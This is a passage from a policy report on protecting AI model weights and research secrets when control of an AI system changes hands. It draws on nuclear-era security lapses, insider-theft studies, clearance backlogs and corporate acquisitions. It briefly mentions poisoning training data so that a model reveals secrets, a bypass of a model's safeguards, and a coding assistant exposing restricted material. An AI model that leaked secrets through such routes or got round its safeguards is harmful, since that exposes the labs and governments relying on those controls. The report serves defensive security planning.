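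Returning the programme to the Army would have meant a second handover within about a year. The Army had also been in charge when the sergeants and Simons took their souvenirs. Congress left the programme with the civilians, and the Commission lasted until a 1974 law abolished it. In a separate dispute, the armed forces sought custody of the finished bombs.

### The missing bottle and the hearings of 1949

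On 7 February 1949, staff at the Argonne laboratory near Chicago found that a bottle holding about 289 grams of uranium had disappeared from a storage vault. They told the Commission's local security officer a week later. The Chicago office thought somebody had misplaced the bottle or emptied it into a can of scrap for recovery, and assigned a technician to find out. The work was slow because only careful laboratory analysis could show whether the missing uranium had been mixed with uranium of a different enrichment.

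The Chicago office informed Washington on 21 March, and no one called in the FBI for another week. The commissioners were formally told in mid-April and notified the Joint Committee on 27 April, 79 days after the discovery, according to the Department of Energy's *The Art of Administration*, a later chapter of the same official history. The *New York Daily News* ran the story on its front page on 18 May. By then the laboratory had recovered all except about four grams of the uranium, but had not recovered the bottle.

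Hickenlooper, who had lost the committee chair when the Democrats won back Congress, demanded Lilienthal's resignation on 22 May and accused him of "incredible mismanagement". Besides the missing uranium, he cited the number of emergency clearances, the resignations of senior staff, a building at the Hanford plutonium works whose estimated cost had risen from nearly $9 million to over $20 million, and a public fellowship for a Communist student. The hearings ran from 26 May to 25 August.

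The committee was divided. The majority found, in an 87-page report, that the Commission had much to be proud of and that the individual security cases gave no reason to condemn its procedures. Hickenlooper's three-page minority report concluded that the Commission's security was loose, its management was inadequate and it had made too little progress on weapons.

Neither verdict is conclusive. The majority had political reasons to defend the Commission, and the committee's new chairman, Brien McMahon, had sponsored the law that created it. Hickenlooper was up for reelection in 1950, and he based his findings partly on secret testimony that outsiders couldn't check. The public thought Hickenlooper had lost, but the hearings exhausted Lilienthal, who left office the following February.

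The delay at Argonne counts against the Commission, and Lilienthal admitted that it had waited far too long to call the FBI. Its managers assured the committee that nobody had stolen anything, and Senator William Knowland reasonably asked how they could be certain. But by 1949 the handover was two years old, so the missing bottle is better evidence about the Commission's ordinary standards than about the risk of a transfer. These correspond to *h*₁ and *m* in the previous section's model.

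### Dating a loss by when it happened

Sorting the losses by the date of the event, instead of the date of the headline, changes which institution looks careless.

| What was lost | When | Holder at the time | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon papers, to two sergeants | March 1946 | Army | A tip to the FBI, by April 1947 |
| Vial of plutonium, to Simons | 1946, by July | Army | A tip to the FBI, in 1950 |
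| Information from employees' files, to Thomas | February 1947 | Commission | His own article, in June 1947 |
| Bottle of uranium at Argonne | By 7 February 1949 | Commission | The laboratory's own staff noticed |

Headlines about the first and last of these appeared under the Commission, as did the news of Simons's arrest. The two thefts from Los Alamos happened under the Army, so they are evidence about the Army's security. But a newspaper reader between 1947 and 1950 could easily have concluded that the civilians were losing atomic secrets that the Army had kept safe.

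The incidents don't show that the Commission was the safer holder either. Argonne's staff noticed their missing bottle, while the Army's plutonium stayed under a house until the homeowner talked. But the bottle held 289 grams and the vial only a small sample, which is much easier to overlook. Four incidents are also too few to compare the two institutions, especially as the Army ran the programme during the war and the months of demobilisation after it, and the Commission ran it in peacetime.

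The record of actual spying looks more favourable to the Commission. The Joint Committee reported in 1951 that the FBI and other agencies knew of no successful atomic espionage against the United States since mid-1946. It classed the Simons case separately, as a serious breach that had not helped the Soviet Union. The known spies had been active during and just after the war. David Greenglass, a machinist at Los Alamos who gave a Soviet courier sketches of the bomb, left the Army in 1946, and Klaus Fuchs, the British physicist who betrayed the most, returned to Britain that June. Investigators caught both men in 1950, when the Commission was running the program.

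The improvement began in the second half of 1946, about six months before the Commission took over from the Army and before the FBI started its investigations, so neither can have started it. The spies' departure explains the change at least as well as any new procedure does. Demobilisation may therefore have made small thefts easier at Los Alamos while removing the people who were doing the most harm.

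The committee could also count only the spies who had been discovered. Oscar Seborer, an electrical technician at Los Alamos who spied for the Soviet Union, left the Army in early 1946. Two historians brought his story to light in 2019, according to the Los Alamos National Laboratory, more than forty years after the Commission ceased to exist.

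## Staff who leave, leak or are recruited by rivals

The people who took papers, plutonium and secrets out of Los Alamos all had permission to work there. A new holder of an AI system faces the same risk from authorized staff. It can change the locks and cancel old accounts, but it needs the existing staff to run the system, and it can't search their memories.

### What fits in a researcher's head

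Algorithmic insights are the part of an AI system that a person can most easily take with them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report based largely on the judgment of 20 experts, lists 44 ways an attacker could get them. Most of these also threaten model weights. Of the six that RAND added for insights, five rely on people or on watching and listening: former employees, drawing secrets out of someone in conversation, spying from outside a building, spying from inside it, and looking over someone's shoulder at a screen. The sixth is poisoning training data so that a model reveals secrets.

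How a secret can get out depends mostly on its size. A researcher can remember a new way of prompting a model, or an idea that takes a few lines to write down. Some of the most valuable ideas are this small. The experts thought that the attention mechanism, on which modern language models depend, could have leaked through an overheard phone call. Model weights, or a training pipeline with tens of thousands of lines of code, must be copied as files. But an engineer who built the pipeline can build something similar elsewhere, and will remember which approaches failed.

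These ideas can substitute for a lot of hardware. From 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months. A rival that learned a year's worth of them would gain about as much as it would from nearly tripling its computing power. A thief without the chips, data and engineers to use such a secret might have to sell it.

Staff can leave with information they remember, without creating the record that copying a file usually leaves. The experts rated the risk from former employees as serious even when the attacker is an amateur, because success depends more on the lab's carelessness than on the attacker's skill.

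### Dividing the knowledge

RAND's main answer is compartmentalization, or dividing information so that few people know all of it. The report sets out five levels of protection for insights, against the same five classes of attacker as the levels for weights. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | How the lab divides information | Some of the rules for staff |
|---|---|---|
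| 1 | No formal division | Non-disclosure agreements that cover insights |
| 2 | Teams share sensitive work only with those who need it | Exit procedures, security training, protection for whistleblowers |
| 3 | Named compartments, each with a list of who may enter | Screening of new hires, software that flags unusual behaviour |
| 4 | Separate encryption keys for each compartment | Searches on leaving secure areas, approval for foreign travel |
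| 5 | Nobody works in more than one of the most sensitive compartments | Clearance or an equivalent check, no remote work on insights |

The experts agreed that compartments were essential, but they disagreed about whether the upper levels justified hindering research. AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas, which level 5 makes very difficult. Compartments can also fail when a coding assistant with access to the whole codebase shows employees material they aren't allowed to see.

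A handover makes it harder to keep knowledge compartmentalized, because the new holder wants to know what it is getting and departing engineers have to explain their work to successors. Writing everything down can put knowledge that was spread across ten people into a single document that anyone could copy, but without a written record the new holder may lose that knowledge when those people leave. A reasonable compromise is to write a separate document for each compartment and give it only to the person taking over that work.

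### From an uncertain job to a copied file

The CERT program at Carnegie Mellon University has collected cases of insider crime since 2002. *A Preliminary Model of Insider Theft of Intellectual Property* (Moore, Cappelli and colleagues, 2011) examined 48 of these cases and found two main patterns.

In 27 cases the insider acted mostly alone. Employees who had helped create a product came to feel that it was partly theirs. Something such as a refused raise or the threat of layoffs led them to look for another job. Once they had an offer, they copied the work to take with them. More than a third had no particular plan for it and took it just in case.

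In the other 21 cases, a leader recruited or guided insiders. The head of public finance at one securities firm had his employees collect documents, then resigned over a weekend on behalf of the whole group, which started work at a competitor the following week. There were signs of dissatisfaction in only 10% of the cases with a leader, compared with 33% of the others, so a lab that watches only for unhappy staff will miss many thefts.

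A handover can give staff most of these motives at once. They may not know whether they will keep their jobs or their shares, and a state may turn some of them away because of their nationality. Someone who joined a company to work on medicine may not want to work for a defence ministry. Rivals can time their offers to the handover. Staff may also leave together, as nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to do in November 2023, and a team that does so can combine knowledge that the compartments had kept separate.

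Compartments make group theft harder to hide. In just over half of the cases with a leader, the main insider had access to only part of the target and had to get more, often by recruiting colleagues. Each recruit is another person who might report the plan.

### The last weeks before departure

In 56% of the 48 cases, the insider stole information within a month of resigning. In 29%, the thefts began more than a month before the insider left.

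Moore, McIntire and colleagues (2013), in *Justification of a Pattern for Detecting Intellectual Property Theft by Departing Insiders*, tried to work out how far back an employer should check. Of 93 thefts in the CERT database, 26 had suitable facts and exact dates. The researchers fitted a curve to the number of days between each insider's last theft and last day at work. Under that curve, the chance that a review of the final *d* days would cover the last theft is

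*P* = 1 − (1 − 0.02049)^*d*

This gives 35% for a three-week review, 71% for 60 days and 93% for 130 days. The 60-day figure is a rough estimate, because the curve fitted the data poorly and failed a standard test (*p* = 0.017). The researchers used it because it was the best of those they tried.

The sample also contains only people whom US courts dealt with, and only thefts that the employer discovered after the insider had left. It therefore can't show what share of departing staff steal, or how often an employer catches someone in time. The researchers also assumed that most of the harm comes after departure, which would let an employer confront the thief and limit the damage. That may be true of a customer list, but with model weights the damage may be done as soon as somebody else has a copy.

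A review of this kind takes little work when few people leave. A lab with 2,000 staff and 200 departures spread evenly over a year would have about 33 people under a 60-day review at any time. If 500 people left during a six-month handover, the number would be about 160, and the security staff who do the reviews might be leaving too.

Some victims found out only when the thief used the material. One man demonstrated a slightly altered version of his former employer's software at a trade show, where his old colleagues saw it. A stolen training method would be much harder to spot, because a rival could use it privately and sell only the resulting model.

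### Linwei Ding and Xuechen Li

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, uploaded more than 2,000 pages about the company's AI computing systems to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023, according to VOA Chinese's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). He began while a young Chinese technology company was trying to recruit him, and later founded his own company. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the material to his own computer.

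The 2024 indictment describes how he avoided notice. He pasted text from Google's files into a notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them. In early December 2023 he signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential Google material in his possession. Google found the earlier uploads only after he resigned, when it learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as another company's chief executive.

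A jury convicted former Google engineer Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. On 20 August the judge threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not proved that Ding meant to help the Chinese government or knew that he would, but the theft convictions stood (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, and in October the US government sanctioned his company and four related investment entities.

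The judge found the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Even so, Google took more than a year and a half to discover the first uploads. Those uploads ended eight months before the engineer resigned, so a review of his last 60 days on Google's network would have missed them.

Xuechen Li, an engineer at Elon Musk's company xAI, accepted a job at OpenAI. In August 2025 xAI sued him, alleging that he had copied confidential files about its Grok chatbot on 25 July and resigned three days later. A month later it sued OpenAI. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case against OpenAI in February 2026 and again, this time for good, on 15 June. She ruled that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to take secrets, or that Li disclosed any in a presentation he gave while OpenAI was recruiting him (The Straits Times'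 *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026)). The ruling did not settle whether Li took the files.

The two cases show how staff can take AI secrets outside a handover. Google was not changing hands. xAI had merged with the social network X four months before Li resigned, but its accusations were about a job offer, not the merger. Only the analogy with CERT's cases suggests that staff would take secrets more often during a handover.

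### Dismissed officials in 2025

The change of US president in January 2025 is a clearer example of staff trouble during a handover. On 13 February the Department of Energy began dismissing recently hired or promoted staff at the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons. Press reports put the number at 300 or more, while the department said it was fewer than 50. Within about a day the agency was withdrawing most of the dismissals, but it had trouble reaching some of the staff because it had already cut off their work email.

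Cutting off access at once is sensible if an employee may steal something. But the agency did so before working out which staff it needed, and without a reliable list of their private contact details. An AI lab that made the same mistake might lock out the only engineer who knew how to restart a training cluster.

Foreign governments noticed the wider cuts to the federal workforce. CNN reported in February 2025 that, according to US intelligence, Russia and China had told their intelligence services to step up recruitment of US national security staff, including people who had lost their jobs or feared they would. In March, Max Lesser, an analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, described a network of supposed consulting firms, linked to China, that was advertising for laid-off officials. In April, US counterintelligence agencies warned current and former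 officials about such approaches.

These reports are good evidence of attempts, but they don't show that any dismissed official gave away secrets. The approaches take little effort, so they could be worthwhile for an intelligence service even if very few succeed.

### Paying Soviet weapons scientists to stay

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, thousands of weapons scientists faced falling or unpaid salaries. In 1992 the Russian authorities stopped a group of missile specialists at a Moscow airport on their way to North Korea. That year the United States, the European Community, Japan and Russia agreed to create the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, which paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research. It paid them directly so that their institutes couldn't keep the money. A similar centre opened in Ukraine.

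The Moscow centre did not start work until 1994, more than two years after the Soviet collapse, which was too late to help scientists who were ready to leave at once.

The best evidence that such payments worked comes from a survey of 602 Russian physicists, chemists and biologists that Deborah Yarsike Ball and Theodore Gerber published in 2005. About a fifth said they would consider working in a country such as North Korea or Iran, and scientists with Western grants were less likely to say so. But what scientists said they would consider may differ from what they would do, and those who won grants may have had better prospects at home anyway.

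A separate US programme with a similar aim had trouble reaching the scientists it was meant for. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, reported in 2007 that more than half of the scientists paid in the projects it examined had claimed no experience with weapons of mass destruction. Some were too young to have worked on Soviet weapons.

The payments probably reduced the risk, but nobody can say by how much. They are an imperfect model for AI. A modest grant could make a large difference to a Russian physicist whose salary had stopped, but an AI researcher may have an offer worth millions of dollars from a company in the same city and can legally accept it. The more useful lesson for a handover is that the money should be ready before the uncertainty starts.

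### Warning the public

Some employees disclose information because they think the public is in danger. A researcher who tells a regulator that a model failed a safety test needs the test results, but not the weights or the training code. It is therefore better to judge a disclosure by what the person took, how much, and whom they gave it to than by whether the employer objected. Someone who posts the weights online to expose bad security has still released the system.

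US trade secret law already makes part of this distinction. Since 2016 it has protected people who disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of the law. It offers much less protection to people who go to the press, or who report conduct that is dangerous but legal.

Exit controls can easily flag the wrong person. Resentment, arguments with managers and sudden interest in old documents may precede a complaint as well as a theft. In June 2026 a former xAI engineer sued the company, alleging that it fired him for repeatedly raising concerns about safety and bias in Grok, according to Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*. These are allegations, but they show why managers who are the subject of a complaint shouldn't decide who counts as an insider threat.

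Exit agreements can also silence people without protecting secrets. In 2024 OpenAI dropped terms under which departing employees could lose vested shares unless they promised not to criticise the company. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put both exit procedures and whistleblower protection at level 2, so a lab that adopts only exit procedures falls short of RAND's benchmark.

A handover makes it harder for staff to know where to report concerns. The manager who would normally hear them may be leaving, and in a state takeover the government may be both the regulator and the new owner. An independent inspector with authority over both institutions, appointed before the handover, would give staff a lawful alternative to leaking.

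### Pay, notice and limits on the next job

Retention pay is the simplest way to keep people. It works best if staff hear about it with the first news of the handover and receive it in stages, some well after the cutover. With a single payment date, staff can collect the full amount and leave the next day. Administrators and security staff should get it too, since they control access to the systems, and it is more likely to keep them because rivals are less likely to be offering them millions.

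But money does not remove the temptation to copy. According to xAI, Li sold about $7 million of its stock in the days around the alleged copying. The leaders in CERT's cases rarely showed dissatisfaction, and a higher salary might not have stopped them.

A notice period gives the employer time to review logs and arrange a successor, but it is dangerous if the employee keeps full access. It is better to remove access to sensitive material on the day someone resigns and keep paying them to answer questions. The employer also needs old logs. Ding's first upload came 19 months before he resigned, so two years of records would have covered it, but not 60 days.

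Of these measures, only non-compete agreements, which stop people from joining a rival for a time, also delay the use of what people remember. Even a few months could matter, because some insights keep their value only for weeks. But almost all such agreements are unenforceable against employees in California, where many of the leading labs have their main offices. The Federal Trade Commission tried to ban non-competes nationwide in 2024, but a federal court in Texas blocked the rule. English courts will enforce non-competes if the restriction is reasonable.

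A non-compete doesn't stop a foreign employer who ignores it, and it can penalize honest staff who simply don't want to work for the new holder. If the lab announces one as part of a handover, some people will leave before they have to sign. Paid leave of three to six months, offered to the few dozen people who know the most, would provide much of the same delay with less resentment.

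## Security clearances and foreign researchers in a state project

Retention pay and paid leave only work for people the new holder can employ. If the US government took over an AI company and classified its work, secrecy rules could exclude some of the company's staff, even if both sides wanted them to stay.

The government can classify only information that it owns or controls, or that was produced for it, so a private lab's research is normally unclassified. After a takeover, officials could classify the weights and the best training methods as Secret if a leak could seriously damage national security, or as Top Secret if the damage could be exceptionally grave. The National Security Agency is considering a narrower step, requiring clearances for sensitive cryptography work with AI, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*.

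### Who needs a clearance

If the company became a government contractor, its staff would come under the contractor rules in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. To see classified information, an employee needs a clearance at the right level, a need to know that information, and a signed non-disclosure agreement. Whether an employee needs a clearance depends on access, so an administrator who can open the weights needs one and a cook who sees nothing classified doesn't. The company also needs its own approval, which requires some senior managers to hold clearances.

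Applicants fill in Standard Form 86 (SF-86), which asks about their homes, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, travel, debts, drug use and arrests. Investigators compare the answers with official records. For a Top Secret clearance, they usually also interview the applicant and people who know them, and some agencies add a polygraph. Officials then judge whether any of the findings, such as heavy debts or close relatives living under a hostile government, make the person a risk.

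Only US citizens can get a clearance. A life spent abroad is much harder to check than one spent in the United States, and a foreign state has legal power over its own nationals. China's 2017 intelligence law, for example, requires Chinese citizens to support the state's intelligence work. A researcher who was born in Shanghai and became a US citizen is eligible, though having parents who still live there may delay the application or lead to its denial.

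The closest a non-citizen can get to a security clearance is a Limited Access Authorization. Officials may grant one in rare cases, when a contract urgently needs someone's unusual skills and no suitable citizen is readily available. Quite a few frontier researchers might pass that test. But the authorization covers a single programme or project and goes no higher than Secret, according to DCSA's *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities*, so it could not cover weights classified as Top Secret. (DCSA, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, carries out most government background investigations.) It also excludes intelligence information and anything that officials have not approved for release to the person's home country, which would probably rule out most Chinese nationals. The authorization would not save time either, because applicants go through the same grade of investigation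 as for Top Secret.

### How many researchers are foreign nationals

Company-level figures on foreign researchers are not public, according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*. The article cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, that roughly 70% of leading US-based AI researchers were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023. The share without citizenship is lower, because the estimate includes immigrants who have become citizens and can get clearances, as well as Americans who took a degree abroad.

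The White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025) did count citizenship, and found that non-citizens earn nearly half of AI-relevant PhDs in the United States. But some graduates later leave the country or become citizens. EIG's *H-1B Workers are Critical for AI Dominance* estimates that holders of the H-1B, a temporary visa for skilled workers, make up 4.3% of the US AI workforce. That leaves out permanent residents and people on other visas, and most AI jobs are not frontier research. The PhD figure is probably the best guide of the three, because frontier labs recruit heavily from these programmes. It is consistent with non-citizens making up between a quarter and a half of frontier researchers, but that range is a guess.

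A government can suddenly bar foreign nationals from a company's AI models, as happened to Anthropic in June 2026. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered it to deny foreign nationals, including its own employees, access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Many of its employees are foreign nationals, as Albergotti reported in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* (2026). Anthropic couldn't screen its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Officials acted because of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, not because of anything the foreign staff had done. They used export law, which required neither a takeover nor classification, and lifted the controls on 30 June.

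### How long a clearance takes

In the last quarter of 2025 a contractor's employee waited 227 days for a Top Secret clearance and 156 for a Secret one, according to ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026). Those are DCSA's figures, and they leave out the slowest tenth of cases. The agency's latest figures, also reported by ClearanceJobs, are higher:

| Stage | Top Secret, days | Secret, days |
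|---|---|---|
| Starting the case | 20 | 21 |
| Investigation | 97 | 59 |
| Decision | 126 | 117 |
| Total | 243 | 197 |

The decision now takes longer than the investigation, so hiring more investigators would not be enough to clear a backlog.

Government-wide figures look better. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* for April to June 2026 puts the average DCSA investigation at 60 days for the group that includes Top Secret, down from 157, and 40 days for the group that includes Secret. These figures cover only the investigation stage, and they too omit the slowest tenth of cases. Meanwhile, pending investigations rose from 98,000 in January to more than 152,000. GAO has cited reviews that found inaccurate or inconsistent timing data at several agencies, so small differences between these numbers mean little.

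### A queue of 3,000 people

Suppose 3,000 of a lab's staff need clearances and the government can make 60 decisions a week. The last person gets an answer after 50 weeks, and the average wait is about 25. If the first decision must wait for a 97-day investigation, everyone's answer comes 14 weeks later. If the lab also hires ten people a week who need clearances, the backlog shrinks by 50 a week and lasts 60 weeks. These numbers are illustrative, but the Atomic Energy Commission had a similar backlog in 1947.

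Until the queue clears, the government can stop the work, grant interim access or let uncleared people carry on.

Stopping work until staff are cleared is, in theory, the most secure option. With 3,000 people idle for an average of 25 weeks, the project would lose 75,000 weeks of work, or about 1,440 person-years. Idle researchers would also have time to talk to recruiters, and some staff would still have to run and guard the models.

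Officials can grant temporary eligibility, even for Top Secret, before vetting is complete if they have no adverse information about the applicant. It normally lasts a year at most, which would just cover a 50-week queue. The Performance Accountability Council estimates that about 80% of people in vetting start work before the final decision, although only about half of agencies supplied data and starting work doesn't always mean seeing secrets. A trained spy will probably have a clean form, and could have months of access before an investigator speaks to anyone who knows them. Non-citizens can't get temporary eligibility.

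To let uncleared staff continue, officials would have to delay classifying the work. These staff already know the current methods, and any spy among them has already had a chance to steal, so excluding them on the first day would protect only what the lab makes next. But the next models may be the reason for the takeover, and until officials classify them, they stay under protection that the government may have judged too weak.

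Delay also lengthens the period of higher risk. At the tripled rate used in the earlier example, the chance of a loss rises from 5.8% over six months to 10.9% over 50 weeks.

The best remedy is probably to reduce the number of clearances needed. If only 300 people have access to the weights, the government can decide their cases in five weeks and give interim access to the next group under closer supervision. This does not help the non-citizens. If 900 of the 3,000 are foreign nationals, the queue for everyone else falls to 35 weeks, but the 900 remain excluded after it clears.

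### Spies who pass and researchers who leave

Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, reports that foreign intelligence services already target the labs, and that OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to counter them, partly by hiring from US intelligence. A state project that admitted staff without vetting them would make spying easier. A clearance investigation can reveal undeclared foreign ties, or debts that make someone easy to bribe.

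Security vetting also misses a good deal. Four known Soviet spies passed the wartime checks at Los Alamos: Klaus Fuchs, David Greenglass, Theodore Hall and Oscar Seborer. All except Fuchs were American citizens by birth, so a citizens-only rule would have stopped only one of the four. This doesn't show that foreigners were the safer group, because most of the laboratory's staff were citizens. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two polygraph tests while he was selling secrets to Moscow.

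Excluding researchers from a project also carries a risk, because they can go to work for a rival. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, predicted that the June order would send many Chinese-born researchers back to China, as Kahn reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026). The order applied only to foreign nationals, though Chinese-born Americans might also have felt unwelcome. It lasted 18 days, too short a time to test the prediction.

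The record so far is more reassuring about researchers already in the country. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), around 90% of Chinese researchers who came to the United States for a PhD have historically stayed long term. It found that top AI researchers were still staying, but that fewer may now be choosing to come. Some who are unhappy move to another US company. Yao Shunyu, who left Anthropic for Google, wrote in October 2025 that he had left partly because Anthropic's executives publicly called China a security threat, according to The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025). A classified national project that absorbed several labs would leave such researchers with fewer labs to move to.

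### Qian Xuesen

Opponents of exclusion often cite Qian Xuesen, an engineer who came to the United States from China in 1935 and helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. The Army cleared him for secret work during the Second World War although he was a Chinese citizen. In 1949 he applied for US citizenship.

In June 1950 the US government withdrew the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen's security clearance, alleging that he had belonged to the Communist Party in the 1930s, which he denied. Unable to do much of his work, he decided to go to China. Officials then refused to let him leave. They seized his papers, detained him for about two weeks and restricted his movements for five years, partly in the hope that his knowledge would go out of date. He left in 1955, during negotiations between the two governments over detained citizens, and the next year took charge of China's new missile research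 academy.

Iris Chang, who wrote the biography *Thread of the Silkworm* (1995), found no evidence that Qian had been a spy, though a congressional report in 1999 presumed that he had. The loss of his clearance clearly helped to push him out of America, but how much China gained from it is far less certain. Historians generally credit him with organising China's missile programme and training many of its engineers, but not with creating it alone. The Soviet Union supplied rockets and advisers until 1960, and other Chinese scientists had also come home from the West. Nobody can show that China would have lacked missiles without him, or that he would have stayed in America for good, since his father was in China.

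### Rival proposals

The simplest proposal is to admit only citizens. This fits the existing rules and keeps out the people over whom foreign governments have the most direct power. US officials considered barring the labs' foreign employees from frontier models in 2026, but left the ban out of a June executive order after companies objected, according to reporting by The Information cited in Just Security. Supporters can fairly answer concerns about lost talent by saying that naturalised immigrants could stay and that a lab whose models do much of the research may need fewer people.

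The Just Security article argues instead for vetting people according to what they can access. Most foreign staff would need only basic checks. People who query unreleased models would face a review of their travel, business ties and contacts abroad, and the few who can move raw weights would face the most scrutiny. US arms-export rules already allow some screening based on contacts rather than nationality alone. There is also a wartime precedent, since Enrico Fermi was still an Italian citizen when he led the construction of the first nuclear reactor in 1942.

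This plan is for private labs under export law. In a classified project, it would work only if officials kept some compartments at Secret or left them unclassified. Researchers in those compartments couldn't freely combine their ideas with those of colleagues in more restricted ones. Chinese nationals would remain the hardest cases. The US reviews export licences for them one person at a time, and its policy is to refuse licences for military technology.

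Faster naturalisation would make some foreign researchers citizens, and so eligible for clearances. Immigrants normally need five years as permanent residents first, often after a long wait for that status. The law already lets officials naturalise up to five people a year after one year's residence for an extraordinary contribution to national security, and Congress could raise that limit. New citizens would still have to be investigated, and their relatives abroad could still be a concern. From 2009 the US military offered quick citizenship to immigrants with scarce language or medical skills, but when the Pentagon tightened its checks in 2016, thousands of recruits were left waiting, some for years.

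A company could start vetting its staff before any takeover. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft, proposes five sensitivity tiers, from ordinary office access up to custodians of the weights. Everyone would complete a "Private SF-86", and the company would check it using sources that private firms can lawfully consult. For the top two tiers, it would also interview the employee and referees. It would rescreen staff every 18 months in the lowest tier and every 13 months in the highest. Only people in the highest tier could enter the most secure areas unescorted, and two of them would have to be present at all times. The draft also permits provisional access during vetting, with extra safeguards.

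Thiergart and colleagues call this the strongest feasible private approximation of government clearance, but doubt it is enough against the most capable states. They leave open how to screen non-US citizens to an equivalent standard, and whether labs will need government help through classified contracts, shared information or new legal powers. Under California law, job applicants can request copies of some background reports, and a witness told the Senate that this can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence. Under a presidential memorandum of June 2026, the government may offer AI companies help with vetting. This might let the government keep the sensitive findings to itself and give the lab only a recommendation.

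A lab that did all this would still have to wait for clearances when the government took over. Officials accept earlier investigations only from authorised investigators, so completed private forms might save some of the 20 days it takes to start a case, out of a total of 243. The lab also couldn't request government clearances for everyone in advance, because the contractor rules forbid companies to build up a reserve of cleared employees. It would first need a classified contract, and could then request clearances only for the people who work on it.

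## Who holds the weights in acquisitions, acqui-hires and bankruptcies

When one private company takes over another's AI system, the staff don't need government clearances. But the officials who review the deal may not consider the weights, because most are there to protect competition or get creditors paid. The security of the weights then depends largely on whether the buyer takes the whole company, hires away its staff, or buys what is left after a bankruptcy.

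### Buying the whole company

Before signing, a buyer investigates the target's finances, contracts and security, which is called due diligence. Large deals then wait for competition authorities to review them. The buyer becomes the owner at closing, and engineers may then spend years joining the two companies' networks.

| Step | Custody | Command authority | Where copies are |
|---|---|---|---|
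| Due diligence | Seller | Seller | Seller's sites; the buyer needs documents and test results, not weights |
| Signing | Seller | Seller, within limits set by the contract | No change |
| Wait for approval | Seller | Seller; the buyer may plan but not give orders | No change, unless engineers start merging early |
| Closing | The same administrators, usually now working for the buyer | Buyer | No change if the buyer took the shares; at both firms if it took only the assets |
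| Merging networks | Buyer's administrators, in stages | Buyer | Old systems, new systems and backups made for the move |

The wait for approval limits what a buyer can do about a lab's security. US law forbids the buyer in a large deal from taking control of the target before the waiting period ends. This period is normally 30 days, but much longer if the authorities investigate. In January 2025 three oil companies agreed to pay a record $5.6 million for breaking this rule. A buyer that finds a weakness in a lab's security can point it out and make the seller promise to fix it, but can't put its own people in charge of the lab's security team.

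The merger of SpaceX and xAI in February 2026, which valued xAI at $250 billion, was a much easier case than a sale between unrelated companies would be. Elon Musk already controlled both companies and xAI became a subsidiary of SpaceX, so the weights did not have to move and Musk stayed in control.

### The intruder Marriott bought with Starwood

Marriott's purchase of the Starwood hotel company shows that a buyer can miss a break-in at the company it is acquiring. According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Marriott International, Inc*, intruders broke into a Starwood web server on about 28 July 2014. Marriott announced the purchase on 16 November 2015. Four days later, Starwood told customers about a different breach, in which someone had spent 14 months stealing card details from its hotels.

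Marriott therefore had a clear warning, and it spent the ten months before closing reviewing Starwood's security, including the failures behind the card thefts, but did not find the other intruders. The deal closed on 23 September 2016, and Marriott took over Starwood's network with the intruders still inside. Marriott's systems detected them on 7 September 2018, when they tried to export guest data. By then they had installed malware on more than 480 machines at 58 locations. They exported more data three days after they were detected. The breach exposed 339 million guest records.

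The FTC alleged, among other failures, that the companies kept too few logs to tell authorised from unauthorised activity and often left former employees' accounts open. Both of these failures would matter in any handover.

In 2019 the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), proposed fining Marriott £99.2 million, partly blaming insufficient due diligence (*Intention to fine Marriott International, Inc more than £99 million under GDPR*). The final fine, issued in October 2020, was £18.4 million. It covered only May to September 2018, after a new European data protection law (the GDPR) took effect, so it was not a judgment on the purchase itself. Stephenson Harwood's *An analysis of the Monetary Penalty Notice* (2020) lists four failings: poor monitoring of powerful accounts, poor monitoring of databases, weak control of critical systems and inconsistent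 encryption. The ICO also considered that due diligence must continue after a deal closes, according to Clifford Chance's *UK Information Commissioner Marriott GDPR penalty* (2020).

In the United States, Marriott paid $52 million to settle with 49 states and the District of Columbia, as Perkins Coie's *FTC and State Coalition Settle Data Breach Cases with Marriott* reports. It also accepted a 20-year FTC order, according to NYU's *FTC's Consent Order Against Marriott* (2025). Because Marriott settled, no court tested the FTC's allegations.

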